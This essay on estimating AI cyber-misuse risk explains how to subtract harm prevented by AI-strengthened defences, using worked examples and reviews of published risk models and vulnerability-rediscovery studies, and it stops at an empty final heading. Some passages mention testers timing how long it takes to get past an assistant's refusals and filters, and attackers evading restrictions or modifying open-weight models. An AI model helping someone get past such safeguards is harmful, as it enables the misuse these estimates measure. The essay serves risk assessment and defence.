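# Subtracting the harm that AI defences prevent from estimates of AI misuse risk

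## What models of AI misuse risk count, and where they leave defence out

Models of AI misuse risk estimate how much harm people could do with the help of AI, such as money lost to computer crime or deaths in a deliberately caused epidemic. AI companies and regulators can use these estimates to decide whether a new system is safe enough to release. The field is young, and most companies still check whether a system has crossed some threshold of dangerous ability, which doesn't show how much harm would follow if it had.

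An AI system that helps a criminal break into a company's network can also help the company's staff find and fix the weakness. Anyone estimating the risk must therefore choose whether to measure the harm attackers add by using the system or the net change in harm once defenders use it too. The two figures can differ greatly, and the second can be negative, meaning less harm overall, even when the first is positive.

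### The basic terms

*Expected harm* is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability, usually over a year. A 1% yearly chance of a $500 million loss adds $5 million. The *baseline* is the situation without the AI model, or without any AI, from which an estimator measures change. *Uplift* is how much more a person or group can do because they have an AI system.

Write H(attack, defence) for expected yearly harm, with a 1 where that side uses AI and a 0 where it does not. The baseline is then H(0,0), and three more terms follow:

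- *Gross misuse risk* is H(1,0) − H(0,0), the added expected harm from attackers using AI, with defences held as they were.
- *Net misuse risk* is H(1,1) − H(0,0), the change in expected harm when attackers and defenders both use AI.
- *Defensive credit* is the prevented harm that an estimator subtracts on account of AI-strengthened defences. If the estimator gets it right, it equals H(1,0) − H(1,1), the gap between gross and net.

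Under these definitions, net misuse risk can be negative. When a defender uses AI to fix a flaw, attackers who don't use AI can't exploit it either. If this happens often enough, a world where both attackers and defenders use AI is safer than the baseline.

### From a test score to a yearly loss

Companies mostly measure capability with benchmarks, which score a system on a fixed set of test tasks, such as hacking puzzles. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) object that such a score identifies a hazard but is a poor measure of risk, which also depends on how often attackers would use the ability and how much damage they would do with it. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. Language models write such messages well, yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise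 in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT came out. Lukošiūtė and Swanda think that writing the messages was probably never what limited phishing, though they allow that criminals may just have been slow to adopt the tools.

Quantitative modellers deal with the problem by splitting harm into factors that someone can estimate one at a time. For misuse the usual chain is:

$$\text{expected harm per year} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

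AI could raise any of the four factors. It could bring in newcomers who previously lacked the skill, speed up the work of existing groups, make each attempt more likely to succeed, or let attackers reach richer victims. Because the factors multiply, raising each by a fifth would roughly double expected harm.

### The SaferAI cyber report

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) applies this chain to computer crime. Murray works at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. The report covers nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and method. They range from an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 diverting a company's invoice payments to a leading state's cyber unit stealing missile and aircraft designs. The other seven are data theft with bought passwords, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that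 overwhelm online services with traffic, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity networks. Harm in every scenario is economic damage, measured in US dollars.

Murray and colleagues estimated each attack's probability of success by breaking it into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, such as getting in, moving between machines and taking data out. An attacker has to succeed at every step in a scenario, so the models multiply the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on success at the step before.

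The baseline is a world in which attackers have no AI, or AI too weak to matter. Published numbers for the small-company ransomware scenario show how it was built. The estimate starts with an assumed 700 criminal "affiliates", who carry out attacks with ransomware rented from larger gangs. It narrows these to the 200 organised in groups of about ten people, then to the 80 of those who go after companies of the right size, the 32 who both steal and lock data, and finally the 10 or so who get in through software flaws. Some of these cuts rest on survey figures and others are assumptions.

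| Factor in the baseline | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Success at getting in | 60% | 25% to 90% |
| Success at running malicious code | 50% | 20% to 90% |
| Success at spreading through the network | 65% | 50% to 80% |
| Victim pays | 30% | 15% to 50% |

Six further steps have most likely values between 70% and 90%. Multiplying all the technical steps together gives a success rate of about 6% (Murray and colleagues use a rounder 10% when they work out the number of attempts). Ten groups making 200 attempts each would then succeed in about 130 attacks a year. If 30% of the victims pay the roughly $100,000 that these groups aim for, ransoms come to nearly $4 million, plus the cost of recovery. This calculation only illustrates how the model works, since multiplying most likely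 values does not give a proper average. The ranges matter more, because the low ends of the first two rows give 75 attempts a year and the high ends give 20,000.

### How they estimated the uplift

Murray and colleagues next asked how each factor changes when attackers have AI of a given ability. No one has data that link a benchmark score to, say, the number of ransomware gangs, so they used a modified Delphi study, in which experts estimate alone, discuss one another's numbers and reasons, and then estimate alone again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a companion paper by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), gives the form of the question: if this is the hardest benchmark task an AI system can reliably solve, and the attacker has full use of the system, what value does the factor take? Experts answered each question with a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible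 values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

Collecting estimates from experts is slow, and one scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists. Nine agreed to take part, and they covered only the small-company ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues simulated experts by prompting a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security professionals. One human expert then checked the output for implausible values.

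Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps grew when the estimates were carried through the whole chain, and the humans' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. If the simulated experts had the same bias in the eight scenarios that no human panel estimated, the totals for those scenarios are too low.

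The team combined the answers using Monte Carlo sampling. A computer draws a random value for each factor from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values to get a yearly loss, and repeats this many times with new draws and different experts. The output is a spread of possible losses, so readers can see how unsure the experts were.

With the AI of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest relative rise in amateur invoice fraud. No single factor drove the results in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one. The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts had reasoned that current AI tools would hinder a skilled attacker, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical artefact. The simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the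 baseline had, which excluded the expensive outcomes and lowered the average. I would not give those two declines much weight, and the team advises against using any of the exact numbers for decisions.

"The AI of October 2025" meant a system that could solve 55% of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and 12.5% of the tasks in BountyBench, which draws on 40 real software flaws. Newer systems have passed those levels. Murray and colleagues also ran the models for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, and expected losses rose further.

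It is surprising that invoice fraud ranks first, given Lukošiūtė and Swanda's doubts about AI-written phishing, especially since Swanda co-wrote both papers. Besides writing emails, though, the fraudster in this scenario has to research the victim and alter a real invoice. Still, the uplift figure comes from simulated judgement and the FBI count stops at 2023, so neither is strong evidence about attacks today.

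### Defences held still

Murray and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they worked out in detail how attackers might use AI but did not give similar attention to how defenders might respond, with or without AI. Their reason is that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster, for which they cite two works, one of them about biology. They add that their models can readily incorporate defenders' responses.

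The estimates include defences, but at a fixed strength. In the ransomware scenario, the small company has basic security in place and keeps it at that level throughout. The baseline probabilities draw on facts about protection at the time, such as 34% of medium-sized companies using more than a password to check logins and roughly half of companies running software that detects intruders. In the companion paper, experts estimating the effect of AI on a step were asked to consider which abilities would help an attacker overcome *existing* defences. In the terms above, they were estimating H(1,0), and subtracting the baseline from it gives gross misuse risk. Murray and colleagues attach the same condition to one of their findings, writing that defenders can expect more successful attacks "in the absence of improvement to defenses".

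A head start for attackers justifies leaving defence out of short-term estimates better than long-term ones. The companion paper looks about 12 months ahead, and a slow defender may change little in a year. Over five years, the slow defender has probably adopted the tools as well, so an estimate that still leaves them out would be out of date.

The actual harm could exceed a gross figure, because the simulated experts probably guessed low and the method handles rare catastrophes poorly. Other errors push the figure up. One is leaving out defenders, and another is Murray and colleagues' assumption that attackers get full use of the AI, either by evading a company's restrictions or by modifying an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change.

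The omission also makes the forecasts harder to test. In the companion paper, Murray and colleagues propose that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly loss statistics show no increase, someone should review the model. But loss statistics already reflect defenders' reactions. Flat losses could mean that the predicted uplift never occurred, or that better defences offset it. To tell which, an analyst would need a separate estimate of what the defenders did.

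### Comparing a world with the assistant to a world without it

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts from a question that sounds closer to net risk, which is how much expected harm releasing an AI assistant adds. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, a hypothetical developer wants to show that the added harm is below a set amount. The developer estimates the risk with the assistant on the market and subtracts the estimated risk without it.

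Their model follows inexperienced attackers who each spend some amount of time *t* on an attempt. It needs the number of attempts per year (*a*), the damage per success (*D*), the share of attackers willing to spend each amount of time (*f*), and the probability of success after that much time (*p*). Put together, the uplift is:

$$U = aD\int_0^\infty \left[p_{\text{with}}(t) - p_{\text{without}}(t)\right] f(t)\,dt$$

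In words: for each amount of time, take the extra chance of success that the assistant gives, weight it by the share of attackers who would spend that long, add everything up, and multiply by attempts and damage. Suppose there are ten attempts a year, a success would cost $1 billion, and the assistant lifts the average chance of success from 1% to 3%. The uplift is then $200 million a year. (The printed formula for the case without an assistant contains the success curve for an *unprotected* assistant. That looks like a slip, because the definitions around it call for the curve with no assistant at all.)

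Safeguards enter the risk estimate as extra time an attacker needs. They are the developer's own barriers, such as training the assistant to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and banning accounts. The developer pays testers to get past them and records how long it takes. If an attacker could reach a certain chance of success after ten weeks with an unprotected assistant, and getting past the safeguards takes six more weeks, the attacker needs sixteen weeks to reach the same chance. Some attackers will have given up by then, so the estimated risk falls.

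The "with" case in this model includes the effect of safeguards, which keep the attacker from getting full use of the assistant, but no defensive credit for protecting victims, whatever tools the attacker has. *a* and *D* are identical in both cases, and Clymer and colleagues assume that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. No hospital or power company in the "with" case has used the assistant to protect itself. So although the developer compares deployment with no deployment, the result is still a gross figure for an assistant with safeguards, because it doesn't subtract the harm that defences prevent.

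A developer might argue that a model makes society more robust, so that releasing it is safe on balance even if some people misuse it. Some make this argument for open-weight models in particular. Clymer and colleagues treat it as outside their scope but explain where it would fit. Stronger defences would lower the damage from a successful attempt or the probability of success. Their example is using AI to find and fix software flaws quickly, as in the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. If the assistant itself strengthens defences, the damage figure *D* may differ with and without it. The developer then can't multiply the whole calculation by a single damage figure, and has to estimate the harm with and without the assistant separately before subtracting.

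## How the subtraction is done, with a worked example

To get a net figure from a gross one, an estimator also needs H(1,1), the expected harm when both attackers and defenders use AI. The arithmetic is short but easy to get wrong, because the harm that a defence prevents depends on how much attack there is.

In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into companies, 10% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million, so expected harm is $100 million a year. When the criminals start using AI, they make 1,500 attempts a year and 14% succeed, which raises expected harm to $210 million. Gross misuse risk is the increase of $110 million. Of this, $50 million comes from the extra 500 attempts at the old success rate, $40 million from the higher success rate on the original 1,000 attempts, and $20 million from the higher success rate on the extra 500.

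Now the companies also get AI and fix enough weaknesses to cut the success rate by 40%, from 14% to 8.4%. Expected harm falls to $126 million. Net misuse risk is therefore $26 million, and the defensive credit is $84 million.

| Who uses AI | Attempts | Success rate | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, H(0,0) | 1,000 | 10% | $100m |
| Attackers only, H(1,0) | 1,500 | 14% | $210m |
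| Defenders only, H(0,1) | 1,000 | 6% | $60m |
| Both, H(1,1) | 1,500 | 8.4% | $126m |

### Why last year's attacks give the wrong credit

A new defence blocks part of the attackers' added harm as well as part of the harm that already occurred each year, and the subtraction should include both. Here the defence would have cut last year's harm by $40 million, from $100 million to $60 million. It also blocks 40% of the $110 million in added harm, which is another $44 million. An estimate based only on last year's harm leaves out that $44 million and gives a net increase of $70 million, nearly three times the correct figure of $26 million.

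Attack and defence multiply. If attackers' AI multiplies expected harm by *m*, and defenders' AI then removes a share *d* of it, the net change is:

$$\text{net} = H(0,0) \times \left[m(1-d) - 1\right]$$

With *m* at 2.1 and *d* at 0.4, the bracket is 0.26. The net change is zero when *d* equals 1 − 1/*m*, which is about 52% in this example. If AI multiplied attackers' harm by ten, defenders would have to block 90% of it to return to the baseline.

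The order of the steps changes how much of the effect is attributed to each side, but not the total. If attackers get AI first, they add $110 million and the defence then removes $84 million. If defenders get it first, they remove $40 million and the attackers then add $66 million. The total is +$26 million either way, and the mistake above comes from taking one number from each order. Murray and colleagues had a similar problem when they divided the rise in risk among their four factors. They used Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change, and calculated them on logarithms because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. In this example, the same averaging in dollars would attribute +$88 million to the attackers and −$62 million to the defence.

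Some defences don't scale with the number of attacks. The Golden Gate Institute, in *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, points out that a customer's security team may lack the capacity to work through everything its tools flag. If the companies' AI could stop only 40 break-ins a year, however many criminals tried, it would save $40 million in either world, and the correct net figure would be +$70 million. Repairing a flaw does scale, because it blocks every attacker who tries to use that flaw. Estimators have to know which kind of defence they are assessing before they choose a formula.

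### Three places to put the defence

The estimator can subtract inside the chain by lowering either the success rate, as in the example, or the damage per success. For instance, good backups might leave the success rate at 14% but cut the damage to $600,000 per success, and expected harm would again be $126 million.

A cut at one step is not always a cut of the same size in the whole chain. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a proposal for common danger thresholds across AI companies, give a formula for an attacker who can get in either by phishing or through a software flaw:

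$$p_{\text{entry}} = 1 - (1 - p_{\text{phishing}})(1 - p_{\text{flaw}})$$

If each route works 30% of the time, the attacker gets in 51% of the time. If AI-written fixes halve the success rate of the software route, the attacker still gets in 40.5% of the time, which is only about a fifth less often. Halving the success rate of a step that every attacker has to pass would halve the success rate of the whole attack.

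The estimator can subtract the defensive credit as a separate term at the end, leaving the attack model unchanged. This is practical when one team has published a gross figure and another wants to adjust it. The second team needs the full harm with AI-using attackers, H(1,0), because the credit is a share of that total. In the example, the credit is 40% of $210 million.

The estimator can account for defence in the baseline by starting from a world where defenders already have AI. Baseline harm is then $60 million, and attackers' AI raises it to $126 million, an increase of $66 million. This correctly measures how much harm attackers' AI adds once defences have improved. To get the net change from a world without AI, the estimator must also subtract the $40 million of harm that defenders' AI prevented before attackers got AI. Choosing a baseline is harder for a single new model, because defenders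 may already have other models that do the same job.

### Counting the same benefit twice

An estimator who puts one defence in two of these places counts it twice. For example, the estimator might lower the success rate to 8.4%, which gives $126 million, and then also subtract the $84 million credit, which leaves $42 million. Harm would appear to have fallen by $58 million from the baseline when it had actually risen by $26 million.

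Counting the defence twice is harder to notice when the baseline comes from recent statistics. Suppose the companies already had their AI defences when someone collected the loss data, so the recorded harm was $60 million. An estimator who mistakes this for the harm in a world without AI would multiply it by 2.1 for the attackers, then cut the result by 40% for the defence, and get about $76 million. The correct figure is $126 million, because the recorded $60 million already included the cut.

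The same thing can happen within the chain. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues leave out any step that could fail only for a reason already covered by an earlier step. The same rule should apply to defences. If a fix is counted as stopping criminals from getting in, it shouldn't also be counted as lowering their chance of spreading through the network, because the model estimates that chance only for those who got in. When two tools both help, their percentages can't simply be added either. If one blocks 25% of otherwise successful attacks and another independently blocks 20% of the rest, together they block 40%, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 of the attacks still succeed.

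### What the percentage applies to

Anterola and colleagues tested how much defence might change their gross estimate. They calculated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year to a baseline of $500 billion in global cybercrime harm. This estimate assumed no defensive benefit, which they listed as a limitation. About 73% of the added harm, $49.65 billion, came from the two lowest tiers of attacker, who mostly use phishing, email fraud and common malware. Anterola and colleagues think AI defences are most mature against these attacks, but they call this their own judgement and cite no measurement.

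They then reduced that part of the added harm by 25%, 50% and 75%, which brought the total to $55.5 billion, $43.1 billion and $30.7 billion. Even if defence cancelled that part entirely, $18.25 billion would remain from more skilled attackers, still far above the $1 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues use as a reference level. They therefore conclude that their verdict on public access doesn't depend on leaving out defence against common crime.

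These reductions apply only to the harm that AI adds. In the worked example, a 40% reduction would cut $110 million to $66 million, but this leaves out the $40 million that the same defence saves on the original $100 million. The gap is much larger in the cybercrime estimate, because the baseline harm from the two lowest tiers is $260 billion. A defence that blocked a quarter of *all* successful attacks in those tiers would save about $77 billion. This is more than the whole $67.9 billion, so harm would fall by nearly $10 billion overall. Blocking about 22% of the attacks would bring the net change to zero.

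This is not evidence that public access lowers harm. Anterola and colleagues describe most of their inputs as illustrative assumptions, and they chose the split between kinds of crime to add up to $500 billion. That total includes spending on security, which a better defence wouldn't reduce in proportion. It also rests partly on surveys of victims, some of whom probably already had AI-based filters, so the baseline probably already includes part of the benefit. The estimate of added harm from attacks may also be too low, because the calculation counts only the additional attempts and leaves existing attackers at their old success rate. In the worked example, that method would give 500 × 14% × $1 million, or $70 million, instead of $110 million.

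A fall in the total could also hide a rise in one kind of attack. Email filters that protect small firms from fraud do little for a large company whose network a skilled gang has already entered. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) observe in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that the same AI system can favour offence in one domain and defence in another. It is therefore safer to subtract separately for each kind of attack and publish those results along with the total.

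### How each side responds to the other

In the example so far, the number of attempts stays at 1,500 whatever the defenders do. Real attackers and defenders react, and the Golden Gate Institute gives several reasons why better tools for attackers may increase successful attacks by less than one would expect.

Speeding up an attack brings diminishing returns, because a criminal who can write scam emails faster soon runs out of employees who are easy to identify and deceive. Work also piles up at steps AI hasn't sped up, such as using stolen logins or laundering the money. Some steps took little effort to begin with, so automating them changes little. More attempts also make it more likely that someone notices the method and blocks it. A member of the institute's expert panel said ransomware attacks surge when an easy way in appears, then drop off within a couple of weeks because the gangs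 have run out of vulnerable victims. Some attackers also hold back for fear of arrest or retaliation.

So an AI tool that lets criminals work twice as fast wouldn't necessarily produce 2,000 attempts in the example. The 1,500 should already account for these limits.

The institute also describes "thermostatic" effects, in which a rise in attacks leads victims to train their staff better and software makers to spend more on security. These reactions can happen without any AI, so crediting them to AI is another way to count a benefit twice. Suppose that ordinary precautions would have cut the $210 million by 10%, to $189 million, and that the full 40% cut includes this reduction. Expected harm with both sides using AI is still $126 million, but AI-strengthened defences account for only $63 million of the $84 million reduction. An estimator who credits AI with the full $84 million wrongly includes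 the $21 million that ordinary precautions, such as staff training, would have prevented anyway.

Attackers react to better defences. Murray and colleagues expect more people to attempt a crime when it is more likely to succeed, although their models leave this out. By the same reasoning, a lower success rate could deter some criminals. If a tenth of the attempts stopped, expected harm in the example would fall from $126 million to about $113 million, and the net increase would halve to $13 million. But if another attempt takes almost no money or effort, criminals might try more often to make up for their failures. With 1,800 attempts, harm would be $151 million and the net increase $51 million. Criminals can also move to weaker targets, and the Golden Gate Institute notes that the fastest attackers can pick the slowest defenders.

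The adjustment takes time, and the institute thinks rapid change generally favours attackers until conditions settle. Defenders have to test a new tool before they rely on it, because a false alarm can shut out real customers. If the 40% cut in the example took effect only halfway through the year, that year's harm would be $168 million and the net increase $68 million, even though the defence would be just as effective once in place.

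### Why net figures are less certain

Subtracting two uncertain numbers gives a smaller number with a larger error. Suppose the gross increase is $110 million, give or take $40 million, and the credit is $84 million, also give or take $40 million. Each "give or take" is one standard deviation, a range that contains the true value about two times in three if the errors follow a bell curve. When the errors are independent, their squares add:

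$$\sqrt{40^2 + 40^2} \approx 57$$

The net increase is then $26 million ± $57 million. In this example, attackers' AI almost certainly adds harm when defences stay fixed, but there is about a one in three chance that the net change is negative. Reporting only the $26 million would omit this uncertainty.

The two errors are rarely independent. With a correlation of *ρ* between them, the error in the net figure is:

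$$\sigma_{\text{net}} = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{gross}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{credit}}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_{\text{gross}}\,\sigma_{\text{credit}}}$$

| Correlation between the errors | Net increase |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | $26m ± $69m |
| 0 | $26m ± $57m |
| 0.4 | $26m ± $44m |
| 0.9 | $26m ± $18m |

Errors in the gross increase and the credit are somewhat positively correlated because the credit is a percentage of the harm. If harm with AI-using attackers is really $250 million instead of $210 million, the gross increase is $40 million larger, but a 40% defence also prevents $16 million more, so part of the error cancels. If the rest of the uncertainty in the credit comes from not knowing how well the defence works, and is unrelated to the attack estimate, the correlation is 0.4 and the net error is about $44 million.

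Experts' general outlook can instead make the errors in the two estimates negatively correlated. Someone who believes that new technology usually helps attackers might set the attackers' gains too high and the defenders' too low. When the defenders' gains are subtracted from the attackers', those errors add up instead of cancelling.

In Murray and colleagues' simulation of attacks, each draw uses one expert's ranges, which keeps a pessimist's estimates together. A net model could do the same for both attack and defence by calculating the difference between H(1,1) and H(0,0) within each draw before combining the draws. This keeps any correlation in the experts' answers, which a team loses if it publishes gross risk and defensive credit as two separate ranges. The method can't correct an error that all the experts share. The problem is also likely to grow as AI improves, since the spread of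 estimated losses widened with assumed capability in nearly all of the nine cyber models.

### Attacks that use no AI

Suppose that 600 of the 1,500 attempts in the example involve no AI and succeed 10% of the time, causing $60 million of harm. The other 900 use AI and cause $150 million. Cutting every success rate by 40% prevents $24 million of harm from the attempts without AI and $60 million from the attempts with it. If the estimator subtracts only the $60 million, the increase is $50 million. Subtracting both amounts reduces it to $26 million.

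In real crime figures, the part without AI may be much larger. People reported losses of $20.877 billion to the FBI's complaint centre in 2025, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million, about 4%. The FBI warns that this could be too low because victims often can't tell what a criminal used, according to iTnews's *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. If the figures are accurate, a defence that prevented about 4.5% of the other losses would save as much money as was lost in all the AI-related complaints. But much of this crime is fraud, and fixing software flaws would do little to stop it.

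One reason to subtract all of the prevented harm is that the victim's loss is the same however the criminal got in. Corsi and colleagues treat society as a whole as the party that AI affects, and from that point of view the $24 million matters as much as the $60 million. The totals also don't add up if the estimator leaves out the $24 million. Adding $50 million to the original $100 million predicts losses of $150 million, but the companies in the example lose $126 million. In practice, an estimator also often can't find out which of the attacks that a fix prevented would have used AI.

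One objection to subtracting prevented crimes that don't involve AI is that most readers would take "AI misuse risk" to mean harm done by people misusing AI, and preventing ordinary computer break-ins doesn't reduce that harm. Suppose the same companies also lose $1 billion a year to crimes committed without AI, and the new defence cuts those losses by 5%. The $50 million saving turns a net increase of $26 million into a net decrease of $24 million, while the people misusing AI do exactly as much damage as before. A regulator who saw only the final figure could miss a growing problem. Another objection is that it becomes harder to decide where the subtraction should stop. If prevented break-ins count, someone could ask why the estimate leaves out the money that AI saves hospitals, and the risk estimate would turn into a general account of AI's costs and benefits.

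The objection about the name is right, but an estimator can change the name and still keep the $24 million. The $26 million measures the net change in harm from cyberattacks, so the estimator can call it that and list the $60 million and the $24 million separately beneath it.

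## How much harm one repaired software flaw prevents

In the worked example, defenders' AI cut the success rate of attacks by 40%. A company that uses AI to search its software for flaws can't observe such a percentage, but it can count the flaws it found and fixed. An estimator then has to convert that count into an amount of prevented harm.

The number of flaws repaired is a poor guide to the harm prevented because attackers never use most flaws. Mosk (2026) argues in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that finding a flaw is valuable only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it. Mosk studied 13 large US firms with early access to a model that is good at finding flaws. Before the firms had the model, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the flaws in these firms' products within a month of disclosure.

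### The value of one fix

A fix protects the users who install it, but it can also show attackers where the flaw was, which endangers everyone who hasn't installed it yet. The value of a fix is the harm it prevents minus the harm it causes in this way:

$$V = r \times e \times D \times c \;-\; s \times D \times (1-c)$$

- *r* is the probability that an attacker would have found the flaw without help. When a defender has already found it, this is called rediscovery.
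- *e* is the probability that the attacker would then have exploited it.
- *D* is the damage if every user were exposed.
- *c* is the share of users who install the fix.
- *s* is the added probability that someone learns of the flaw through the fix and exploits it.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a flaw and, if they find it, a 20% chance of using it to do $5 million of damage. Leaving the flaw in place costs $100,000 on average. If 70% of users install a fix, it prevents $70,000 of that. If the fix also has a 2% chance of leading to an exploit against the other 30%, it causes $30,000 of expected losses, so its net value is $40,000. If that chance is 5%, the expected losses are $75,000 and the fix does $5,000 more harm than good.

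In this example, a fix causes more harm than it prevents if its chance of leading to an exploit is above about 4.7%. That threshold depends heavily on how many users install the fix. If 90% did, a fix with a 5% chance of leading to an exploit would prevent $90,000 of harm and cause $25,000.

In 2004, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, made a similar comparison that was much less favourable to fixes. Rescorla separated the cost of attacks while only a few attackers know of a flaw (*C*<sub>priv</sub>) from the cost of attacks after its publication (*C*<sub>pub</sub>). If *p* is the probability of rediscovery by an attacker, publishing the flaw along with a fix lowers expected costs only when:

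$$p \times (C_{\text{priv}} + C_{\text{pub}}) > C_{\text{pub}}$$

If secret attacks would cost $1 million and public ones $4 million, *p* has to exceed 80%. The threshold is this high because Rescorla assumed that publication always leads to public attacks, while the example above puts their probability at 2% or 5%. Users installed fixes very slowly at the time, and Rescorla noted that automatic installation would make publication look better.

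### Four studies of how often people find the same flaw

Rescorla estimated *p* from how the rate at which people found new flaws changed over time. If people find flaws in random order from a limited pool, new finds should become rarer as the pool empties. The speed of that decline gives the chance that someone finds any particular flaw within a year. If there is no decline, the pool is effectively unlimited and the chance is close to zero.

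The data came from ICAT, a US government index of software flaws, as it stood in May 2003. Rescorla dated each flaw by the release of the earliest version known to contain it, which left 1,391 usable flaws. Reports showed no clear decline over time for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a significant decline. Pooling all the data did produce one, though Rescorla warned that this method exaggerates it. The fitted curve has a time constant of 48.6 months, which implies a yearly chance of discovery of:

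$$1 - e^{-12/48.6} \approx 22\%$$

Rescorla argued that even if attackers eventually found every flaw, most people would rather suffer a loss later than now. If future losses are discounted by 3% a year, publishing a flaw makes sense only when attacks would do at least 12% more damage if an attacker found it first. Rescorla thought this unlikely and concluded that the evidence didn't justify the effort going into finding and publishing flaws. The argument covered routine publication of familiar kinds of flaw, and Rescorla accepted that research into finding flaws automatically might well be worthwhile.

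On a mailing list that year, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that the flaws one person finds are often the ones others are likely to find too. Rescorla replied that how often people rediscover flaws was an open question that needed more study.

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter repeated the test in *Milk or Wine* with more accurate dates for when each flaw entered the software. They took these from the source code history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. Of the 140 flaws reported over 7.5 years, 87 were already in the version they started from. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Only one of seven statistical models fitted well, and it gave an estimate that 67.6% of the old flaws had been found by the end. If flaws are found in random order, as Rescorla assumed, this means that about 14% of the remaining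 old flaws were found each year on average.

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, used a rarer source: data that a private group gave them as researchers at the RAND Corporation. The data covered 207 exploits, pieces of code that each use one or more flaws to attack a system. The group had collected them between 2002 and 2016 and relied on flaws that had no public fix. Ablon and Bogart checked which flaws other people had since found and made public. They then calculated what share of a stockpile its owner would lose each time if they discarded the publicly known flaws at regular intervals. The median was 5.76% for intervals of a year and 0.87% for 90 days. Over the whole 14 years, the share was about 40%.

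Their data also support a higher yearly figure. In a separate analysis of 127 exploits, they estimated an average life of 6.9 years before public disclosure, assuming a constant risk of disclosure. That implies about a 13.5% chance of disclosure each year. Part of the gap probably arises because the stockpile calculation includes exploits of unknown status and others that stopped working when developers rewrote the code. A median also gives little weight to a few years with unusually many disclosures.

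*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted duplicate reports instead. It covered 2,679 mostly serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. A flaw counted as rediscovered if a different person or organisation reported it before a fix was public. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%, with rates of 3.5% for OpenSSL, 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. The Chrome figure was lowered in a revision after the researchers learned that Google's own testing software had generated some of the duplicates.

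| Data | What the rate describes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in many programs, to 2003 | Chance that anyone finds a given flaw, inferred from the decline in reports | near 0 to 22% a year |
| Old flaws in OpenBSD, 1998–2005 | The same | about 14% a year |
| Private exploit stockpile, 2002–2016 | Share that others disclose | 5.76% in a median year |
| Reports on four products, 2009–2017 | Share that a second party reports before the fix | 12.7% |

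### Why the rates differ

The 12.7% covers only the period before each flaw was fixed, because people have little reason to report a flaw once its fix is public. It is therefore not a yearly rate. One person connected with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that a fix could come within seven days. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original report. Records are also incomplete. Two teams found the OpenSSL flaw Heartbleed within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records credit only one.

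The people searching also differed. Ablon and Bogart suggest that makers of private exploits look for different flaws than public researchers do, and use different methods, such as reading code instead of feeding a program random input. The chance that a second party finds the same flaw may also depend on its severity. Bugcrowd, a company that connects outside researchers with software makers, told Herr and colleagues that second parties found 16.9% of its most serious flaws but 28.1% of those one severity level lower.

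None of these studies measured *r*, the chance that an attacker finds what a defender has already found. Duplicate reports mostly show how often defenders find the same flaws as other defenders. The stockpile study shows how often the public finds a flaw that a private group already holds, but it can't detect other attackers who found the same flaw and kept quiet.

The percentage of flaws found by both sides depends heavily on whose list is the denominator. Suppose attackers find 200 flaws, defenders find 10,000, and 80 are on both lists. Those 80 are 40% of the attackers' list but only 0.8% of the defenders'. An estimator who put 40% into the formula for each of the 10,000 fixes would overstate the prevented harm fiftyfold. This mistake becomes easier to make as AI lengthens the defenders' list.

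### What AI does to each term

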